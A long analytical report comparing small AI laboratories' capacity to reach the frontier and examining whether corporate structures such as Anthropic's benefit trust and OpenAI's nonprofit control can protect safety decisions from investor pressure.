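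Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview that the gap in research computing is smaller than it looks, because the large companies spend so much on serving users and on sales. The argument has some merit, but even if Safe Superintelligence spent all of its $3 billion on chips over three years, that would be $1 billion a year, about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had a product. One co-founder left for Meta that October, and three senior researchers, two of them co-founders, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The company still released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026 (Tunguz, 2026). Inkling was the strongest sign so far that one of these laboratories could build a large model. But Mowshowitz judged that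 Kimi K3, released the next day, was ahead of every other open model on raw capability.

Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. It had about 60 employees and had not released a large model when The ATOM Project surveyed American developers that November.

Some of the largest new laboratories are working on something other than frontier language models, so they don't directly test whether a newcomer can build one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 for AMI Labs, which works on models of the physical world. Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus, which reportedly started with $6.2 billion, aims to improve manufacturing.

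An older company, Inflection AI, came closer to such a test, with about 70 employees and about $1.5 billion raised. In March 2024 it announced a model that, by its own tests, reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. GPT-4 was then a year old. Within two weeks, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and it reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection had shown that about 70 people could build a model close to the frontier, but it had too few paying customers to stay there.

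### How far behind open-weight models are

Most of the small developers publish their models' parameters, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a reasonable guide to these developers' position. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three in their October 2025 study. In index points, the gap was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models mostly fare worse on narrower or more recent tests. The table includes estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models*.

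| Tests | Open-weight model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
| CAISI's overall tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| CAISI's overall tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 | CAISI |
| British cyber tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Furniture assembly from photos | Best available, September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
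| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Open models seem to lag by four to eight months, but the real gap is probably larger. The best evidence is that they tend to do worse on questions their developers cannot have seen. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions are public, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

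Tuning to benchmarks would explain this pattern. Distillation would too, if it transfers a stronger model's answers to familiar questions better than its ability to handle new ones. But not every strong result comes from tuning, since K3 placed second on a private office test.

The lag between public releases understates the gap because it leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that a month in 2026 brings more progress than it used to, so the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

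Some tests may overstate the gap. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot switch these off, so on cyber tasks the gap between the closed and open models they can use may be smaller than CAISI measured.

### Following, matching and leading

A few hundred people can clearly follow the frontier, and the final run can be cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or $11 million at the central rates. It scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not far below GPT-5's 150.0. GPT-5 was less than six months older and had taken perhaps 11 times as much compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. But Moonshot also had to pay for research, and it had more than $1 billion in the bank when it released K2.5.

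It is also getting harder to keep up. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. It quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who suggested that the gap in AI "is actually widening". DeepSeek's and Moonshot's fundraising suggests they expect to need much more compute.

A small team's model can match or beat the leaders in one field, as K3 did in web-page coding. In a narrow enough field, the team may not need much money either. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026) found that useful models for jobs such as reading scanned documents or analysing genomes cost from a few thousand dollars to a few tens of millions to train. Such models are often competitive in their own field, but they are not frontier models, because they are not general.

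None of these teams, including the American newcomers, has led the frontier overall. According to Epoch AI, every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

OpenAI led frontier AI development in January 2023 with about 375 employees. It had already trained GPT-4, and Microsoft was paying for its computing. This suggests that a developer can lead with a small staff but not without enough money.

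The table lists the latest reasonably firm figures for each developer. Some staff counts are more than a year old, and the compute figures are not always for the developer's best model.

| Developer | Staff | Money | Known compute | Best model | Behind the frontier at release | Depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 200 credited on V3; growing fast | Over $7 billion raised; about $15 billion more reported | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP (V3.2) | V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | High-Flyer's profits, then outside investors |
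| Moonshot | About 300 | $1.4 billion in cash, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP (K2.5) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4 to 6 months for K3 | Alibaba, Tencent and other investors; allegedly Claude's outputs |
| Z.ai | 883 | $216 million a year on research compute | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP (GLM-4.7) | GLM-5.2, June 2026, and its successor GLM-5.3 | About 6 months for GLM-5.2 | Stock-market investors |
| MiniMax | 385 | $141 million a year on research compute | 512 H800s for three weeks (M1's reinforcement learning) | M3.1 Flash, October 2026 | No firm estimate | Stock-market investors; allegedly Claude's outputs |
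| Ai2 | A couple of hundred | $2.75 million for Olmo 3's training | 1,024 H100s for 56 days | Olmo 3 32B Think, November 2025 | Probably about a year | Donations and grants |
| Arcee | About 30 | $20 million for four models | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Trinity Large, January 2026 | Probably about a year | Prime Intellect's chips and a partner's data |
| Prime Intellect | A few dozen | About $20 million raised by early 2025 | 512 H200s | INTELLECT-3, November 2025 | No firm estimate | Z.ai's open-weight model |
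| Safe Superintelligence | A few dozen | About $3 billion raised | Undisclosed | None public by the end of 2025 | – | Investors; Google's chips |
| Thinking Machines | A few dozen in 2025 | $2 billion raised in 2025 | Undisclosed | Inkling, July 2026 | No firm estimate; behind Kimi K3 | Investors |
| Reflection AI | About 60 in 2025 | $2 billion raised in 2025 | Undisclosed | No large model by November 2025 | – | Nvidia and other investors |

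## Three views on whether company structure can protect safety

Small teams have come close to the frontier, but none has led it without a great deal of outside money. Most people who provide that money want a return, and a safety measure such as a delayed launch can reduce it. Lawyers disagree about whether a company's structure can protect safety from this pressure. Some think investors will get their way whatever is in the charter. Others think a structure can protect safety if people with no financial stake control enough of the votes. A newer argument is that these people may themselves be the danger, because investors often cannot remove them if they use their power badly.

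### Why capital might win anyway

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a company could earn more by polluting. A bidder who plans to pollute offers shareholders a high price for their shares. Many of them would prefer the company to stay clean, but each owns so few shares that refusing would make no difference, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control expect such a bid, so they start polluting before it is made.

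Hart and Zingales suggested that founders take power away from shareholders, for example through special shares or a board like a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they protected themselves against the wrong people. Both companies were private at the time, so they had no large group of small shareholders whom a bidder could persuade to sell. The pressure came from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own valuable stakes and whom the company cannot do without. A cloud company or a few hundred engineers can stop the work, which gives them more power than an unhappy shareholder who can vote or sell.

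Ordinary investors still have influence, mostly just before they invest. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a typical start-up, in which venture capital firms buy preferred shares. These shares usually pay out before common shares and often carry board seats and vetoes over major decisions. If the company does badly and needs more money, new investors may insist that earlier ones give up their preferred shares, or that the company appoint a new board. Frontier developers face these negotiations repeatedly because they raise money so often. OpenAI's early investors had agreed to a cap on their profits. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), SoftBank later made new funding conditional on removing the cap. OpenAI removed it in October 2025.

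Some investor rights last long after the investment is made. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and the FTC noted that all three cloud companies were also building their own AI models. In return for their money, they held shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue. The FTC found that they had also gained some consultation, control and exclusivity rights, though *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) quotes the staff as saying that these rights varied between partnerships.

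The FTC's findings are good evidence that the cloud companies could influence the developers, but the FTC was studying competition, so its findings don't show whether any cloud company used that influence against a safety decision. Its staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and in August 2025 Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain.

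A minority of board seats can carry more power than its share of the votes suggests. Before Anthropic's listing, its charter allowed certain decisions to require either 61% of the directors or the consent of one specific director, apparently the one elected by investors. Directors chosen by the company's trust held four of the seven seats, or 57%, which was below that threshold. Fried and Reiter could not tell which decisions this covered, because the agreement that listed them was private.

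A cloud supplier has power over a developer that depends on it, even without a legal right to control it. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Much of Microsoft's investment was reportedly in credits for its own cloud service. OpenAI now rents from several companies, so no single supplier has as much power over it as Microsoft did. But a developer that lost one of its main suppliers would struggle to replace the capacity quickly, and its executives know this even if no supplier threatens to cut them off.

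The suppliers also have shareholders to satisfy. Microsoft's share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke in 2023. Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value in 2024 as investors worried that it was falling behind in AI. A cloud company that has tied its reputation to one developer won't welcome a long pause by that developer, even if its executives sympathise with the reasons.

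Employees paid only in salary would probably side with a cautious board, since they gain little from a risky strategy and could lose their jobs if it fails. Employees who also own shares can gain more from such a strategy. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, ending with a sale of staff shares in February 2024, so an employee with $1 million in shares at the start would have had about $2.8 million at the end. AI researchers also have little reason to fear unemployment. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of staff shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats this as a likely reason so many employees threatened to leave.

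The risk of losing shares can also keep employees quiet. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they might lose shares they had already earned. According to TechRepublic, Altman said in May 2024 that he was "embarrassed" by this and that the agreement would change. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

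In their letter, Hilton and colleagues wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower laws did not help enough, because they mainly cover illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by taking away money that staff had already earned. A safety-minded board needs to hear bad news from inside the company, and an employee with millions of dollars at stake may decide not to report it.

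Competition can push a developer to take risks even if its investors and staff are cautious. If it turns down a profitable but dangerous product, a rival may launch it, or the engineers working on it may leave and build it elsewhere. Anthropic used to promise to pause work on models it classed as dangerous, but in February 2026 it said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. A nonprofit funded by donations would face the same choice. This is the hardest part of the sceptics' case to answer with a better charter, because the pressure comes from outside the company.

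*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers some remedies, including giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years and fewer if it has accidents. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted away from safety could set easy targets. The chapter cites research showing that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets in their pay plans. Some harms may also appear long after the three years end.

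Another idea is to raise money through unusual loans and use it to pay staff and suppliers in cash. A loan might be forgiven if the company met its social goals, or a low-interest loan might convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. Either arrangement would make drifting from the mission costly for existing shareholders. But a frontier developer needs tens of billions of dollars and probably could not find enough lenders willing to accept such terms. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous not to leave the problem to private companies.

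The chapter's main example is a single event, Altman's return, and its account of what OpenAI's board was thinking is openly speculative. Later events have been less one-sided. When the chapter appeared in March 2025, OpenAI was planning to turn its nonprofit into a large shareholder without control. Two months later, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit's control. Investors got rid of the profit cap but did not get control of the board, which they should also have got if drift were inevitable.

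### Separating votes from money

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman argue that company structure can help protect safety. They are not neutral, because they helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers. But their claims for it are fairly modest, and they write that Anthropic regards it as an experiment. They explain that Anthropic's founders believed a company has to be a technical and commercial leader before it can lead on safety. The founders therefore needed investors, and wanted to let them earn a profit without letting them choose most of the directors.

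The simplest tool is the public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware law requires PBC directors to balance profit against other interests but does not tell them how. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight or only a fifth. A court will accept the decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that at least one person of sound judgement might approve. Directors who fail this test usually owe no damages if the charter protects them, as OpenAI's does.

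Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and the minimum stake needed to sue can be far larger in an unlisted company. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported for OpenAI in November 2026, the required 2% is worth $25 billion. In a listed company such as Anthropic, shares worth $2 million are enough, so one rich sympathiser or a few long-serving employees could bring a case, though they would probably lose. Someone harmed by an unsafe model may have a claim under other laws but cannot sue over the balance itself, because the directors do not owe the public a duty to get it right.

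Directors of ordinary companies have much of the same freedom to put safety first as directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs), because courts rarely second-guess a careful decision by people without a conflict of interest. Fried and Reiter think PBC status helps when the sacrifice of profit is large, obvious and long-lasting. OpenAI's charter goes further than the law does by requiring directors to consider only the mission, not profit, on safety and security matters.

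Special shares can give their holder the right to choose directors but almost no claim on profits. The right is in the company's charter, so the holder can go to court if the company ignores it. But choosing directors doesn't let the holder give them orders. At Anthropic, a director chosen by the trust has to weigh profit and public benefit under the same rules as the other directors, and learns about most problems from the same executives. The shares also raise no money, so the company still has to offer outside investors terms they will accept.

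Anthropic gave these shares to trustees with no financial interest in the company. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors after consulting the company, and can ask it for the information they need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets.

It is less clear who would act if the trustees did nothing. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a bad trustee, but this one has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues say the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this odd. Shareholders might sue a trustee who damaged the company, but they have little reason to sue one who let it make money unsafely. The trust is therefore better protected against trustees who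 are too strict with the company than against trustees who are too lenient.

There is some evidence that control by people without a profit motive can work. Foundations control many large companies in Europe, and studies have found that these companies do fairly well financially and are better able to resist pressure for quick profits. The studies also suggest that foundation directors do best when they see themselves as owners. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which makes that less likely, and by early 2025 two of the original five had stepped down without being replaced.

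Fried and Reiter doubt that these companies are a useful comparison. The foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk uses the company's profits to fund medical research, and profits from the chocolate company Hershey support a school in the same way, so both foundations want their companies to make money. A guardian of AI safety has a harder job because it may have to tell a company to give up a profitable product. The foundations' success is therefore weak evidence that such a guardian would succeed.

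A board safety committee can be more directly involved in company decisions. OpenAI's committee can require safety measures and halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair must not sit on the for-profit company's board. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Without such a law or an outside agreement, a board that sets up its own committee can usually weaken or dissolve it. A committee also can't stop a rival's launch, and it is unlikely to object to a danger it hasn't been told about.

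OpenAI's committee is harder to abolish because the two attorneys general made it a condition of accepting the company's new structure in 2025. They had this power because OpenAI began as a charity. In Delaware, normally only a charity's directors or the attorney general can sue to enforce its purpose. The attorneys general can intervene if the OpenAI Foundation appoints or fails to remove directors who act against the mission. They are the only outsiders in any of these arrangements who can act for the public and hold no shares.

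Law professor Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite, thinks attorneys general are usually too busy and short of staff to police nonprofits properly. Attorneys general would also find it hard to judge whether a particular model was safe, and a future one might agree to looser conditions. Other developers can't easily copy the arrangement, because a company that was never a charity has no charitable purpose to enforce.

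These tools seem better at protecting people who want to choose safety than at making anyone choose it. That protection is still useful, because a director who fears dismissal by investors may not even bring up safety. But it means safety depends heavily on who the trustees and directors are.

### When guardians do harm

Fried and Reiter start from the same weakness in their study of what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors for the sake of a mission. Guardians are hard to reward for doing well, because no one can measure a goal such as benefiting humanity the way accountants measure profit. Investors usually cannot punish them for doing badly either. Most critics conclude that guardians will give in to investors and do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much and end up hurting both the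 investors and the mission.

They found only three companies in which guardians and investors had sharply different aims from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board with nine independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors were responsible for the social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

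In May 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Israeli law did not allow the local licensee to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the West Bank, so in July the company announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew his licence. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and several lawsuits followed. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the occupied territories, including the West Bank, where the directors had tried to stop sales.

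Fried and Reiter call this result "double trouble" and call the chance of it happening elsewhere "Ben & Jerry's risk". They think it happened again at OpenAI, where directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety but then had to take him back. Most of those directors lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers later left.

Their remedy is a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. Anthropic's trust has had one from the start, though Morley and colleagues call it a "failsafe" and say that the required majority grows over time. Fried and Reiter expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, because guardians who know investors can dismiss them will push the company somewhat towards its mission but will not do anything that most shareholders strongly oppose. They also expect any future company with guardians to copy the idea. Gioino (2026),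 in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, notes that the OpenAI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not give their new companies guardians.

The harm to Unilever's investors is less certain than the paper suggests. Fried and Reiter link the dispute to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value and to its chief executive's departure. But Unilever published disappointing results around the same time. The headline of one news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices, and another connects the chief executive's exit to a failed deal with the drug company GSK. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

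A more important reply is that the guardians failed because they had too little power. Ben & Jerry's directors could object to a licence, but they couldn't stop Unilever from giving the business away. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, gives this account of the company's history and blames an unaccountable parent company. At OpenAI, the directors had full legal control but could not keep the staff. In both cases, people with more practical power reversed what the guardians had done. That fits the theory of amoral drift at least as well as Fried and Reiter's theory.

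It is also hard to know whether OpenAI became less safe because its directors acted. The researchers who left might have gone anyway, and nobody knows what the company would have done if the board had never challenged Altman. Fried and Reiter concede that the guardians' motives were unclear in both cases and may have been personal or political.

The kill switch lets investors settle a safety dispute with the guardians, even though the investors would lose money from a delay. Fried and Reiter think investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really in danger, but in a real dispute the guardians would probably say that a model was dangerous and the investors would say that it was not. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes guardians less able to protect the public, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI had one too.

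Their warning about bad judgement still seems right. Guardians chosen for their principles can pick the wrong fight or start one they cannot win, and a structure meant to last for decades has to work even when run by people its founders never met. A company could reduce that risk without giving investors the final word by defining the guardians' powers more narrowly, limiting their terms, or requiring them to publish their reasons. Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's when Unilever separated its ice cream business in 2025, introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out three directors. They are challenging it in court, so even a modest reform may need to be in the rules from the beginning.

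### Where the predictions differ

The three views lead to different expectations about how a developer will behave.

| | If capital wins | If structure can hold | If guardians are a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety measure would cost a lot of money | The company weakens or avoids it | Directors accept the cost, because investors did not choose them | Guardians whom investors can't remove may insist on it, even if it is likely to backfire |
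| Guardians have strong powers on paper | They rarely use them, and lose when they do | They use them when needed, mostly through their choice of directors | They go too far if nobody can remove them, and hold back if investors can |
| The company needs new funding | Each round takes away some protection | Protections survive if an independent person or official must agree to any change | Investors want a kill switch, or pay less for their shares |

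Small sacrifices for safety provide little evidence about which of the three views is right. A company might delay a minor product to improve its reputation, and its investors might agree. A better test would be a delay that cost billions of dollars while a rival was about to launch something similar, especially if the chief executive opposed the delay.

Guardians who never use their powers are even harder to interpret. They may have so much influence that the company avoids proposing anything they would reject. They may just as well have given up, or fear dismissal. Outsiders could tell the difference only if the company published more about what the guardians asked for and how it responded.

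New funding is easier to watch because changes to a charter leave a public record. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave each side something, and a stock market listing could be its next test. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. If the attorneys general refused and investors still bought the shares, that would be good evidence that a structure can hold. If they agreed, it would suggest that even protections backed by public officials last only until the company needs enough money.

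## OpenAI: a nonprofit board under pressure from capital

A nonprofit board has legally controlled OpenAI since 2015, but it has changed the organisation's structure twice to raise money. When it dismissed the chief executive in 2023, he was back within days. The nonprofit kept several important powers in the latest restructuring, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on them.

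### Why a charity set up a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The founders expected donations to pay for the research. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but the charity received only about $130 million.

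In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said it changed course because its board had decided by 2018 that donations could never cover the cost of chips and competitive salaries. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. OpenAI also put the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions of dollars, which seems far too high, since Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was only $1 billion. But the basic argument holds without that figure, because GPT-4's final training run alone reportedly cost most of what the charity had ever received.

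In 2019 the board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

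The board kept all its legal power in 2019, but OpenAI now depended on investors who could refuse to give it more money and on employees who owned part of the company.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. The four were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and two outsiders, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. They did not legally need anyone else's permission, because investors had no vote and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

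In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever also said that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

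More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Microsoft, whose servers OpenAI depended on, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. The planned sale of staff shares was also in doubt. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives*. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

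So the employees prevailed, with Microsoft's help, although no court or shareholder vote had overruled the board.

OpenAI denies that employees acted for money. In its letter to the attorney general, it called the claim outrageous and said there was "zero support" for it. The motives are hard to separate, because an employee who trusted Altman and resented the lack of an explanation would have signed the same staff letter as one worried about the share sale.

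Safety was also probably not the main issue in the dispute. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that a board cannot remove a popular chief executive without the staff's support, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model and explained why.

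### Investors' terms

OpenAI's next restructuring began with its fundraising. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, set a similar condition in the spring of 2025 when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion.

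OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". OpenAI wanted the attorney general's approval at the time, so it had a reason to make the need to restructure sound urgent. The economist Luigi Zingales disputed this need. He argued that capping returns at 100 times the original investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money, and that the real purpose of restructuring was to escape the mission.

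Obsolete points out that the caps would only have mattered if OpenAI became enormously valuable, so investors who insisted on removing them must have thought this was a real possibility. In that case, the nonprofit was also giving up something valuable.

The first plan, from December 2024, would have given investors nearly everything they wanted. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity with a minority stake, working on health care, education and science. The board could propose this, but the attorneys general could go to court to stop it. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

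Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. She and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had made several changes after talking to them. OpenAI also had some leverage. Its executives reportedly told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, although Altman later said he had assured Bonta that it would not make that threat.

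Microsoft could also have blocked the restructuring. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Microsoft agreed in return for a 27% stake, then worth $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's models until 2032. Under the earlier deal, OpenAI could have ended that access by declaring that it had built AGI. Now an independent panel has to verify the declaration, and Microsoft keeps its access even if OpenAI has built AGI.

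The table is based on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that urged the attorneys general to block the original plan.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
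| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Of the nonprofit's remaining powers and OpenAI's commitments |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once OpenAI builds it | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The attorneys general won substantial changes to the plan, but the nonprofit still lost a lot compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and investors got rid of the caps. On October 28, 2025, the day OpenAI announced the deal, Obsolete reported that SoftBank had approved its remaining $22.5 billion.

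It is hard to tell whether the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a fair price. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, but OpenAI has never published the details of the old profit caps, so outsiders cannot work out what the profits above them might have been worth. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Since the company started at a valuation of $500 billion, it would have to be worth more than roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

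Musk's lawsuit was the last serious threat to the restructuring. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the judge said before the trial that she could block the restructuring if he had the right to sue over it. Musk lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict left the new structure in place but did little to settle whether his claim was true.

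### What the attorneys general secured

California Attorney General Bonta said that OpenAI's concessions would ensure that it made safety a priority (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The terms are in a memorandum that his office and OpenAI had signed the day before (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

The Foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, although Transformer describes the Foundation's power to remove directors as exclusive.

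Such a removal would be difficult. If every ordinary share carried one vote, the Foundation's 26% would have been too small to block it alone, but about 90% of the other shares would have had to vote for it, which was impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacements. Its share of the votes shrinks as OpenAI sells new shares, so a removal could become easier over time.

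On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and the rule explicitly excludes "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This rule is probably the most important protection in the agreement, because a director who votes to delay a launch does not have to show that the delay is good for business.

The rule's weakness is its unclear scope. Whether to release a model is clearly a safety question, but it is less clear whether the rule covers cutting the testing budget or signing a sales contract that makes a later delay very expensive. *Not For Private Gain* notes that OpenAI has not published its interpretation, and criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

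A contract between the Foundation and the company backs the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safety measures and halt releases. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings and must receive all the information its directors regularly get. The full statement of the committee's powers dates from September 2024 and is not public.

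The attorneys general can monitor this. Senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or any serious reduction of its rights. Bonta can hire experts to study such a proposal at the Foundation's expense.

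But the right to notice does not give Bonta a veto, so if he objected, he would have to go to court and argue that the directors had broken their duties or the agreement. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. It therefore protects the Foundation's control quite well from investors, but less well from the Foundation's own directors, who could choose to give it up.

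### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's board has eleven members, and nine of them also make up the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of the people voting would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and dismiss directors means nothing if the nine are loyal mainly to the company.

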